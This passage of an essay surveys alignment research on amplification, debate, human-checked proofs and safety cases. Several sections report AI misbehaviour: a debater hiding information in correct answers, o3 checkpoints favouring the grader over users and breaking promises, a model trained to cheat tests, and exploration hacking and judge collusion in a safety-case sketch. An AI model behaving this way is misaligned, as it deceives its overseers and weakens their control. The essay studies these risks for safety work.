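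A list of marks for every possible question would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The judge asks Cliff whether he marks a question, then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier ones. The judge can also test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would need to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to build him up gradually during the debate, because questions to the person may overlap across different branches of the argument.

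Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε, since measuring people's error rate by experiment requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many important questions. Irving replied that on some questions, a larger and more expert team with more time will give better answers. Comparing these with the usual answers gives some idea of the error rate, provided that μ is known. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This bases ε on the point where progress stops rather than on how often people err, and Irving admitted that the option "isn't amazing".

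His first reply works better for slips than for errors of value. A team that spends a day on two medical records will find the misread date. If the question is which patient should have priority, the team's answer may differ from Ruth's because its members have different values, in which case the difference wouldn't measure her error rate. Giving Ruth a day to think avoids this problem, but it won't reveal a view that she would give up only after a year.

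### Checks that the person may carry out wrongly

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a language model makes a claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and a person tests it with a series of small checks. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first.

Three numbers describe a check. If the claim is false and the person carries out the check correctly, it passes with probability at most q. The person carries it out correctly with probability at least c. If the claim is true, an honest model supplies an adequate answer with probability at least a. In the worst case, every check that the person botches passes, so a false claim gets through one check with probability at most

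1 − c(1 − q)

For n checks with the same numbers, the two guarantees are

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ

The limit on false claims holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far. Both expressions shrink as n grows. Extra checks make false claims less likely to pass, but they also give true claims more chances to fail.

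The schedule shows how severe this trade-off can be. Suppose it has 100 requirements, the organiser checks one at random each time, and 90% of the checks are carried out correctly. Keeping the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5% requires 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then only 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be quicker, but the organiser would make no mistakes only about once in 38,000 attempts.

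Zhang and colleagues' more hopeful example uses a product of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The model claims that AB = C. Rather than multiply A by B, the person picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, with a calculating tool to help. In effect, t selects some columns of C, and the check compares their sum with what it should be. For example, take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (0 1; 1 0), C = (2 1; 4 5)

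where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 3. If t is (0, 1), A(Bt) is (1, 3) but Ct is (1, 5), which exposes the error. If t is (1, 0), both sides are (2, 4) and the check passes. The error shows up whenever t includes the second column, which happens half the time. For any wrong C, a random t passes with probability at most 1/2.

With tables of 20 rows and 20 columns, Zhang and colleagues aimed to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true ones at least 90% of the time:

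| Method | False claims accepted (at most) | True claims accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the tables once in full | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks meet both targets, and only with exactly five checks. Four would let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. Full multiplication is an exact test, so its 6.2% comes entirely from the person's mistakes.

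The figure of 1/2 comes from algebra, but the figures for the person come from a formula with assumed values for mental effort and difficulty. If full multiplication were half as difficult as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it would also meet both targets. They have not measured how well people do any of these checks. Their simulations had no human participants. A second language model acted as the verifier, and it did not run the prescribed checks or apply the rule for accepting answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and only 25% of the right ones.

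A high average score from people wouldn't justify a value for c either, because the value has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model answers accurately but presents the evidence so that people are likely to misread it. The value also covers only slips. Zhang and colleagues place preferences and contested judgments outside their guarantees, because there is no agreed truth against which to define an error. Even if Ruth performed every check of a schedule perfectly, that would be no evidence about whether she should put the young first.

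### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought had already tried having people make small checks, in an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence.

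A claim counted as true only if every step of its argument passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges per step. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the best settings for combining the judges' estimates gave the right verdict 69% of the time. They let through one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass has the same drawback as adding checks to a schedule review.

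Other reasonable settings lowered accuracy to as little as 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, and its own staff wrote the arguments. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no smaller claims, reached 65% accuracy, so the experiment did not show that splitting the argument further helped.

Even a careful judge could make some of the errors, because the quotations were misleading. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. More judges would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same quotations.

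Every claim in this experiment was about what a review said, so an expert who had read the whole text could supply the right answer. The experiment therefore tested whether small pieces preserve facts, not whether they preserve somebody's values, which is harder to test without an answer key.

### Whether people can split problems at all

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an earlier experiment at Ought in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in the autumn of 2018. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before handing the notes and code to somebody new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

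In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one player wrote a single wrong line of code. None of the later players found it, because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program. A second look should catch an ordinary slip like this, but only if the person checking can see enough to recognise the mistake.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used the relay in 2022 to argue that people are bad at splitting up problems. A participant had told him that players mostly spent their turns trying to catch up, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted this. He argued that most people in large bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but the bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is difficult. He also argued that a business owner who knew the law would usually write a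 better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

Wentworth presented this as a deliberately one-sided rant. Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, whereas copies of one person would have the same interests and far more labour to spend on coordination. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a company has to train every employee in a new way of working, while developers who use one AI model for every role need to establish it only once, so a much more elaborate method would be practical. Before the relay, Shah had predicted that ten minutes would be too short, and said he would have been considerably more optimistic about thirty.

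Wentworth answered that people with shared goals still need to pass on information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the discussion described a house whose residents trusted one another completely but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They solved this by charging themselves a dollar for each unit of infection risk, so everyone knew how much an outing cost the others without having to hold a meeting.

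The relay can't settle this argument. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they thought experienced players might learn to divide the work better. Their players also had different habits, which copies of a single model would not. But Wentworth's contract example is a serious problem for a system meant to extend someone's judgment. The owner often has preferences like "I'd accept a longer notice period if it meant a lower deposit", which emerge only when somebody who understands the law puts the right choice to the owner. If nobody understands both the law and the owner's preferences, the contract can serve the owner badly even when every small question gets an honest and careful answer.

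The objection does not apply to the power proofs, because a Turing machine's table already splits the work into steps that anybody can do without knowing their purpose. It applies when the steps need judgment, because someone then has to divide the work in a way that keeps together the facts each judgment depends on.

### Correct answers chosen for another purpose

Even if every answer is right and nobody makes a mistake, a debater may still have some freedom in how it reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that it can use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to its task. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with a correct verdict while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance.

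A search problem is the simplest example. A program has to find any one marked entry in a long list, and both halves of the list contain marked entries. If the program favours the second half whenever a hidden fact is true, its answers are always correct, but an observer who sees many of them can infer the fact.

For the main result, Holland and colleagues use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which people's answers vary. At each step of the computation, Alice states the probability that the next bit is a 1. Since honest estimates are never exact, the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice can therefore add a tiny amount Δ to every estimate if the hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false. As long as

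Δ < 1/(16d), where d is about 150K

an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself returns "yes". (K measures how strongly the result depends on small changes in the answers.) Over T steps, the information that the transcript reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of everything there is to learn about the hidden fact. With K = 1, Alice can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly 5.8 million steps.

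The result assumes that the outcome of each step is genuinely uncertain, and it measures what an observer could work out from the transcript, not what a human reader would come to believe. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. A steady bias shows up in this average because random errors mostly cancel. The smallest bias that the challenge is sure to expose is 1/(d√W), which is 1/(16d) for a window of 256 steps, and quadrupling the window halves this limit. A longer window takes the judge more work to check, and a debater could still look for other ways to reveal the fact.

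A user who sees only a correct "yes" or "no" learns nothing about the maintenance, because the question alone determines the answer. But when people read a debater's arguments, or ask for one plan out of many acceptable ones, the debater chooses what they read and can influence their next judgment. Both situations are hard to avoid in a system that relies on human judgment, since people have to read something to judge it.

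## Checking whether the result applies to a trained system

Proofs can allow for human judgment, and even some human mistakes, but most still assume an optimal model or debaters who play close to their best. Engineers have to work with whatever model they have when the training budget runs out, and its answers may differ from those the theorem describes.

### The argument from equilibrium

A reader of Hubinger's proofs turned this worry into an argument:

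1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, amplification, debate and the related schemes would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that reaches the equilibrium.
4. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about models at equilibrium.
5. So those arguments don't establish the safety of any model that somebody actually trains.

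The argument depends on the assumption that PSPACE contains problems outside P. "Can't build" is also meant in a practical sense, since an ordinary laptop can solve small cases of very hard problems. In the one-step strategy for PSPACE, each copy of the person carries out one step of a machine. A laptop could do about a million steps in under a second, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second. A real system might match the theorem on small cases and fail on large ones, and the theorem gives no way to predict where the failures begin.

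Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine (perhaps a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any physical computer. So they doubt that even a superhuman AI would solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve such a problem, they suspect it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If they are right, an AI's advantage over people may come mostly from what it has learned, which the power proofs leave out.

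One reply is that the objection depends on reading the proofs too literally. In the proofs, P stands for whatever a person can do alone. The first premise then becomes "Nobody can build a machine that solves problems a person can't solve", which is much less plausible. Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed to make the proofs work, and thought it reasonable to read them as something like analogies that help compare the schemes' power. He agreed that arguments about the equilibrium may not carry over to real models. He didn't think this necessarily counted against the schemes, but it meant researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

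This reply limits what we can conclude from the proofs. Read literally, they are exact, but on large problems they describe models that nobody can build. They may still apply to real models by analogy, but then the conclusion is only as good as the analogy. The analogy is closer for debate, because real debaters might well narrow a disagreement in the way the debate proof describes.

Another reader doubted that complexity classes measure what makes an AI useful. A complexity class describes how fast the best algorithm runs, not how hard that algorithm is to find. Suppose engineers have no good program for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency, and a general AI writes one that runs in polynomial time. The problem was in P all along, but nobody had found the algorithm.

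Guarantees away from equilibrium are hard to get, because even rare mistakes by a trained model add up over a long chain of questions, just as people's slips do. Training also minimises only an average loss, so a model can come very close to the minimum and still get every question in one chain wrong if those questions are rare in training. Christiano and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2018, writing that the training questions have to cover all the sub-questions that arise, as well as the questions people care about, and that the designer would be responsible for choosing them.

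### Five tasks with a program as the overseer

Their experiments tested whether a real neural network could get near the equilibrium on easy problems. Besides repeating a shuffle, the assistant had to learn four tasks:

- Find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables.
- Add up a function over all six-digit binary inputs that match a pattern.
- Find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links.
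- Find the label of the tree that a given point belongs to, in a forest with 64 points.

In the pattern task, the answer to a question such as 0\*\*1\*\* is the total over 16 inputs, because each of the four stars can be 0 or 1. The program in the overseer's place replaced the first star with a 0 and then with a 1, queried the assistant for the two totals and added them. When no stars were left, the program received the correct value directly. The assistant could therefore learn to answer questions with few stars first and then those with more, much as the induction in a power proof goes from the last step back to the first.

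The route task couldn't start from answers known to be correct in the same way. The program took the assistant's suggestion for a good first step, compared it with a rival (often a random neighbouring point), and kept the one the assistant rated as closer to the goal. Repeating this could improve even an assistant that began with random guesses.

Christiano and colleagues started with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever the assistant matched at least 85% of its training answers. The number of times they consulted the program ranged from 6,000, for the variables, to 24,000, for the routes. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, because the system had to generate the answers it learned from.

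In the shuffle task, the assistant was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at one depth than the assistant was at the depth below, because it needed several correct answers at once. These losses stayed small, but the hardest shuffle questions needed only about five levels of splitting, while the chains in the power proofs can have millions.

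The finished assistant also answers in one step and may use a completely different method from the program that trained it. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. But someone who inspects the strategy has not inspected the trained model's method.

A task that involved values would have been more like the paper's example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Assistants could estimate the costs of each design and identify which passengers it would serve badly. The overseer would have to decide how to weigh the benefits, which risks to accept and how much future costs matter compared with present ones. None of the five experimental tasks contained a decision like this. To test whether amplification extends a person's values, an experimenter would need at least two overseers who disagree, such as Ruth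 and Walter. The experimenter could train one assistant with each and check whether the assistants disagree about new patients as Ruth and Walter would.

### A million steps without a mistake

Seven years later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a long chain of very small tasks can work on real machines. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a whole stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

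Each move was a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The call received the puzzle's general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call. This is nearly the one-step strategy from the PSPACE proof, with short messages and an exponentially long chain, but with a language model in place of the person. Nobody distilled the result into a faster model, so the experiment tested only the amplified system.

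To remove mistakes, the system asked for the same move several times until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9%, the chance of getting every move right is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵ for k = 1, 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made no mistakes.

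Voting worked because the model's mistakes varied. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. But some mistakes recurred in the full run, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by throwing away very long or badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong.

The experiment weakens the argument from equilibrium for moderately long chains, since a real system can follow a strategy perfectly for a million steps. But the solution came from Meyerson and colleagues, who put the strategy in every prompt to study "execution" separately from "insights", their word for ideas about how to solve a problem. If they had written a strategy that moved the stack to the wrong peg, the calls could have followed it just as reliably.

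They suggest that splitting work this finely could make AI safer, because developers can audit narrow calls more easily and the calls have less chance to collude. This is a reasonable defence against a call that misbehaves, but it doesn't help against a harmful strategy, such as the maintenance program that secretly favoured the brother's spare parts, because every call can do its own job perfectly while carrying out the strategy.

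Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let models split up the problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. In the puzzle, voting selects the right move as long as it is the model's most likely answer. If the method were extended to value judgments, such as which patient should have priority, voting would select the model's most common preference, which may not be the preference of anyone the system is supposed to serve.

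### Why laboratories reward checkable answers

Wei Dai has asked why AI companies improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of iterated amplification. In RLVR, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program might run tests on code or compare a math answer with the known solution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in how well models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5 reason and pursue goals over many steps.

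Dai suggested that language models might reason too poorly for amplification to improve them without limit. The problem might also be human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked, or reasoning itself. One person replied that HCH mainly lacks evidence. Copies of a weather forecaster can think for as long as they like, but without new measurements they will still forecast next month's weather poorly, and observing the world often takes much less effort than working something out. They added that RLVR already includes something like amplification, because the model takes a long time to solve a problem and then learns to solve it faster. Another person thought that mathematics and programming supply enough checkable exercises to teach a model good ways of searching for solutions, though only up to a point.

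These are conjectures, and none of them shows that amplification fails. RLVR may be preferred simply because it is convenient to have a program grade the work, whereas amplification was designed to work without such a program.

That program is also an overseer that only follows an algorithm. A test of whether code runs correctly gives the same mark no matter who operates it, so any values the mark reflects come from the people who chose the task and wrote the test. RLVR is therefore useful evidence about what models learn from such an overseer.

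### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. Both can earn a perfect score, so the developers can't tell from the score whether a model is intent-aligned.

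To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. If R is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the measure is

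R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over someone else's. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might act as if users shared it. For the main comparisons of coding style, Højmark and colleagues used odds instead of percentages, since a habit that already appears 98% of the time can rise by at most two percentage points.

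They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, on average over 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

A more serious test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

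In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also picked out a simple example from many transcripts. A user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user and tried to satisfy the grader.

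These figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between coding evaluations, and the invented documents may have favoured one side without anyone noticing. But the results are strong evidence that training can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it thinks earns a reward. The power proofs for imitative amplification avoid this problem by assuming that the model matches the overseer on every question. Real training covers only some questions, and on the others, a model that aims to please the grader can behave differently from one that aims to serve the user.

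An amplified system may have the same problem, particularly if a model imitates the person during training. The user, the person at H and the process that scores the answers may then all be different, and a model that follows the scoring process could disregard both people.

### Debate as a source of rewards

Making the grader's verdicts more accurate is one way to reduce the conflict between graders and users. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate does this. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and both then argued their case. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a comparison set-up known as consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer's argument.

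The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, so a program could check every verdict. Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With the main prompts, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairs. With a simpler prompt, one of the three pairs that improved gained only 7 points.

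Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more correct ones. In training, rewarding wrong solutions reinforces faulty reasoning. The gains appeared when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Once the critic had spoken, the judge also became much less likely to check the solution and instead summarised the critic's view.

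Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The PSPACE proof depends on many rounds of argument, but Elasky and colleagues used only two, in which the debaters spoke at the same time. Their results therefore support independent criticism but don't test whether a long debate can narrow a disagreement to one point.

The paper reports tests of five pairs of models on problems with known answers. No model was trained on the resulting rewards, and the paper leaves open whether the results extend to work that is harder to check. A judge can confirm that a program is wrong by running it on an input where the critic says it fails. No such test exists for "Should C have priority over D?", so a judge might have only the arguments to check.

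### Learning what a judge wants

Even a reliable judge wouldn't guarantee that debaters learn the right answers. The power proofs assume that the debaters already play perfectly under the judge's rule. Lechner and colleagues assume instead that the debaters know only a range of possible rules and have to discover the true one. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the judge's verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer. This setup is closer to the problem of learning whether the overseer is Ruth or Walter.

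One example repeats a single yes-or-no question. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and Bob chooses a reply of "yes" or "no". If Alice uses the good argument, the judge returns the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the bad one, the judge repeats Bob's reply. Neither debater knows in advance which argument is good.

Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which happens with probability 1/4. If Bob replies with the same wrong answer, the judge approves it. Alice has won, so she has no reason to change and can repeat her mistake forever. Training that minimises Bob's worst-case number of losses wouldn't rule out his agreeing with her, even though it seems foolish. In the worst case, Alice always has the right answer and the good argument, so Bob loses every round whatever he says, and all his strategies are equally good by this standard.

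The solution is to count only the losses that a debater could have avoided, known as regret. Lechner and colleagues prove that

wrong answers ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret

If Bob minimises his regret by always contradicting Alice, she finds the correct answer and the good argument after an average of 1.5 losses.

In another example, opposing debaters with this better objective can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look at cooperation more closely. But their cooperating debaters share the aim of finding the truth, and the original reason for making debaters compete was that one of them might be dishonest.

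The judge's mistakes can also lead the debaters to make a larger number of mistakes. For one set of possible rules, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts on average, the debaters can make at least 1.5k mistakes. In harder cases the number grows in proportion to k × d, where d is the most mistakes the best learner could be forced to make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each case, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but with debate it may stay well above the judge's error rate.

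### What a safety case has to add

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case based on a debate theorem would need. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work with false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

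The sketch makes four main claims, and a debate theorem supports only part of the argument:

| Claim | What a theorem can contribute | What the company still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has nearly reached the equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium strategies | Training finds these strategies, and the debaters don't avoid any that would earn a high reward |
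| Near equilibrium, the agent is nearly always correct | The debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete tree of arguments | The complete tree gives true answers, its judges have little systematic bias, and small errors don't change the result |
| The agent stays correct in use | Nothing | Training continues, with updates often enough to correct new behaviour |
| The remaining mistakes are tolerable | Nothing | A few mistakes can't cause serious harm |

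For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking. A debater might never try a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, so training would never reward that argument. The scores could then stop improving, which would look like an equilibrium. One possible check is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas of this kind but no reliable method.

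The second claim uses an imaginary calculation that follows every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. A theorem may show that debate approximates this calculation, provided the protocol prevents debaters from hiding flaws where nobody can find them, but it can't show that the calculation leads to the truth. Some of what experts know, such as which research projects look promising, comes from long experience and may be hard to defend step by step. A false argument might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice.

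The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgment, so the company would need evidence both that people judge well and that the model represents their judgment accurately. The model might misrepresent it deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

The last two claims depend on how much harm can happen before training corrects it. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most proportional to

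ρ × k × √T

If the company can lose at most £1 on each decision and updates the agent every 100 decisions, the bound on its losses over a million decisions is £100,000 (1 × 100 × 1,000) times some constant. That may be acceptable for research that people will check. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ, the most that a single decision can lose, would be enormous, and correcting the agent afterwards would be too late.

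Buhl and colleagues confined the sketch to questions about AI research and excluded any that involve value judgments. It would cover which rule a program should use for storing old results, for example, but not whether a hospital should treat the young first. They expected people to have less moral and emotional bias about AI research than about many other subjects, but they still thought getting good human judgments would be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They did not believe anyone could yet turn the sketch into a strong argument that a system was aligned.
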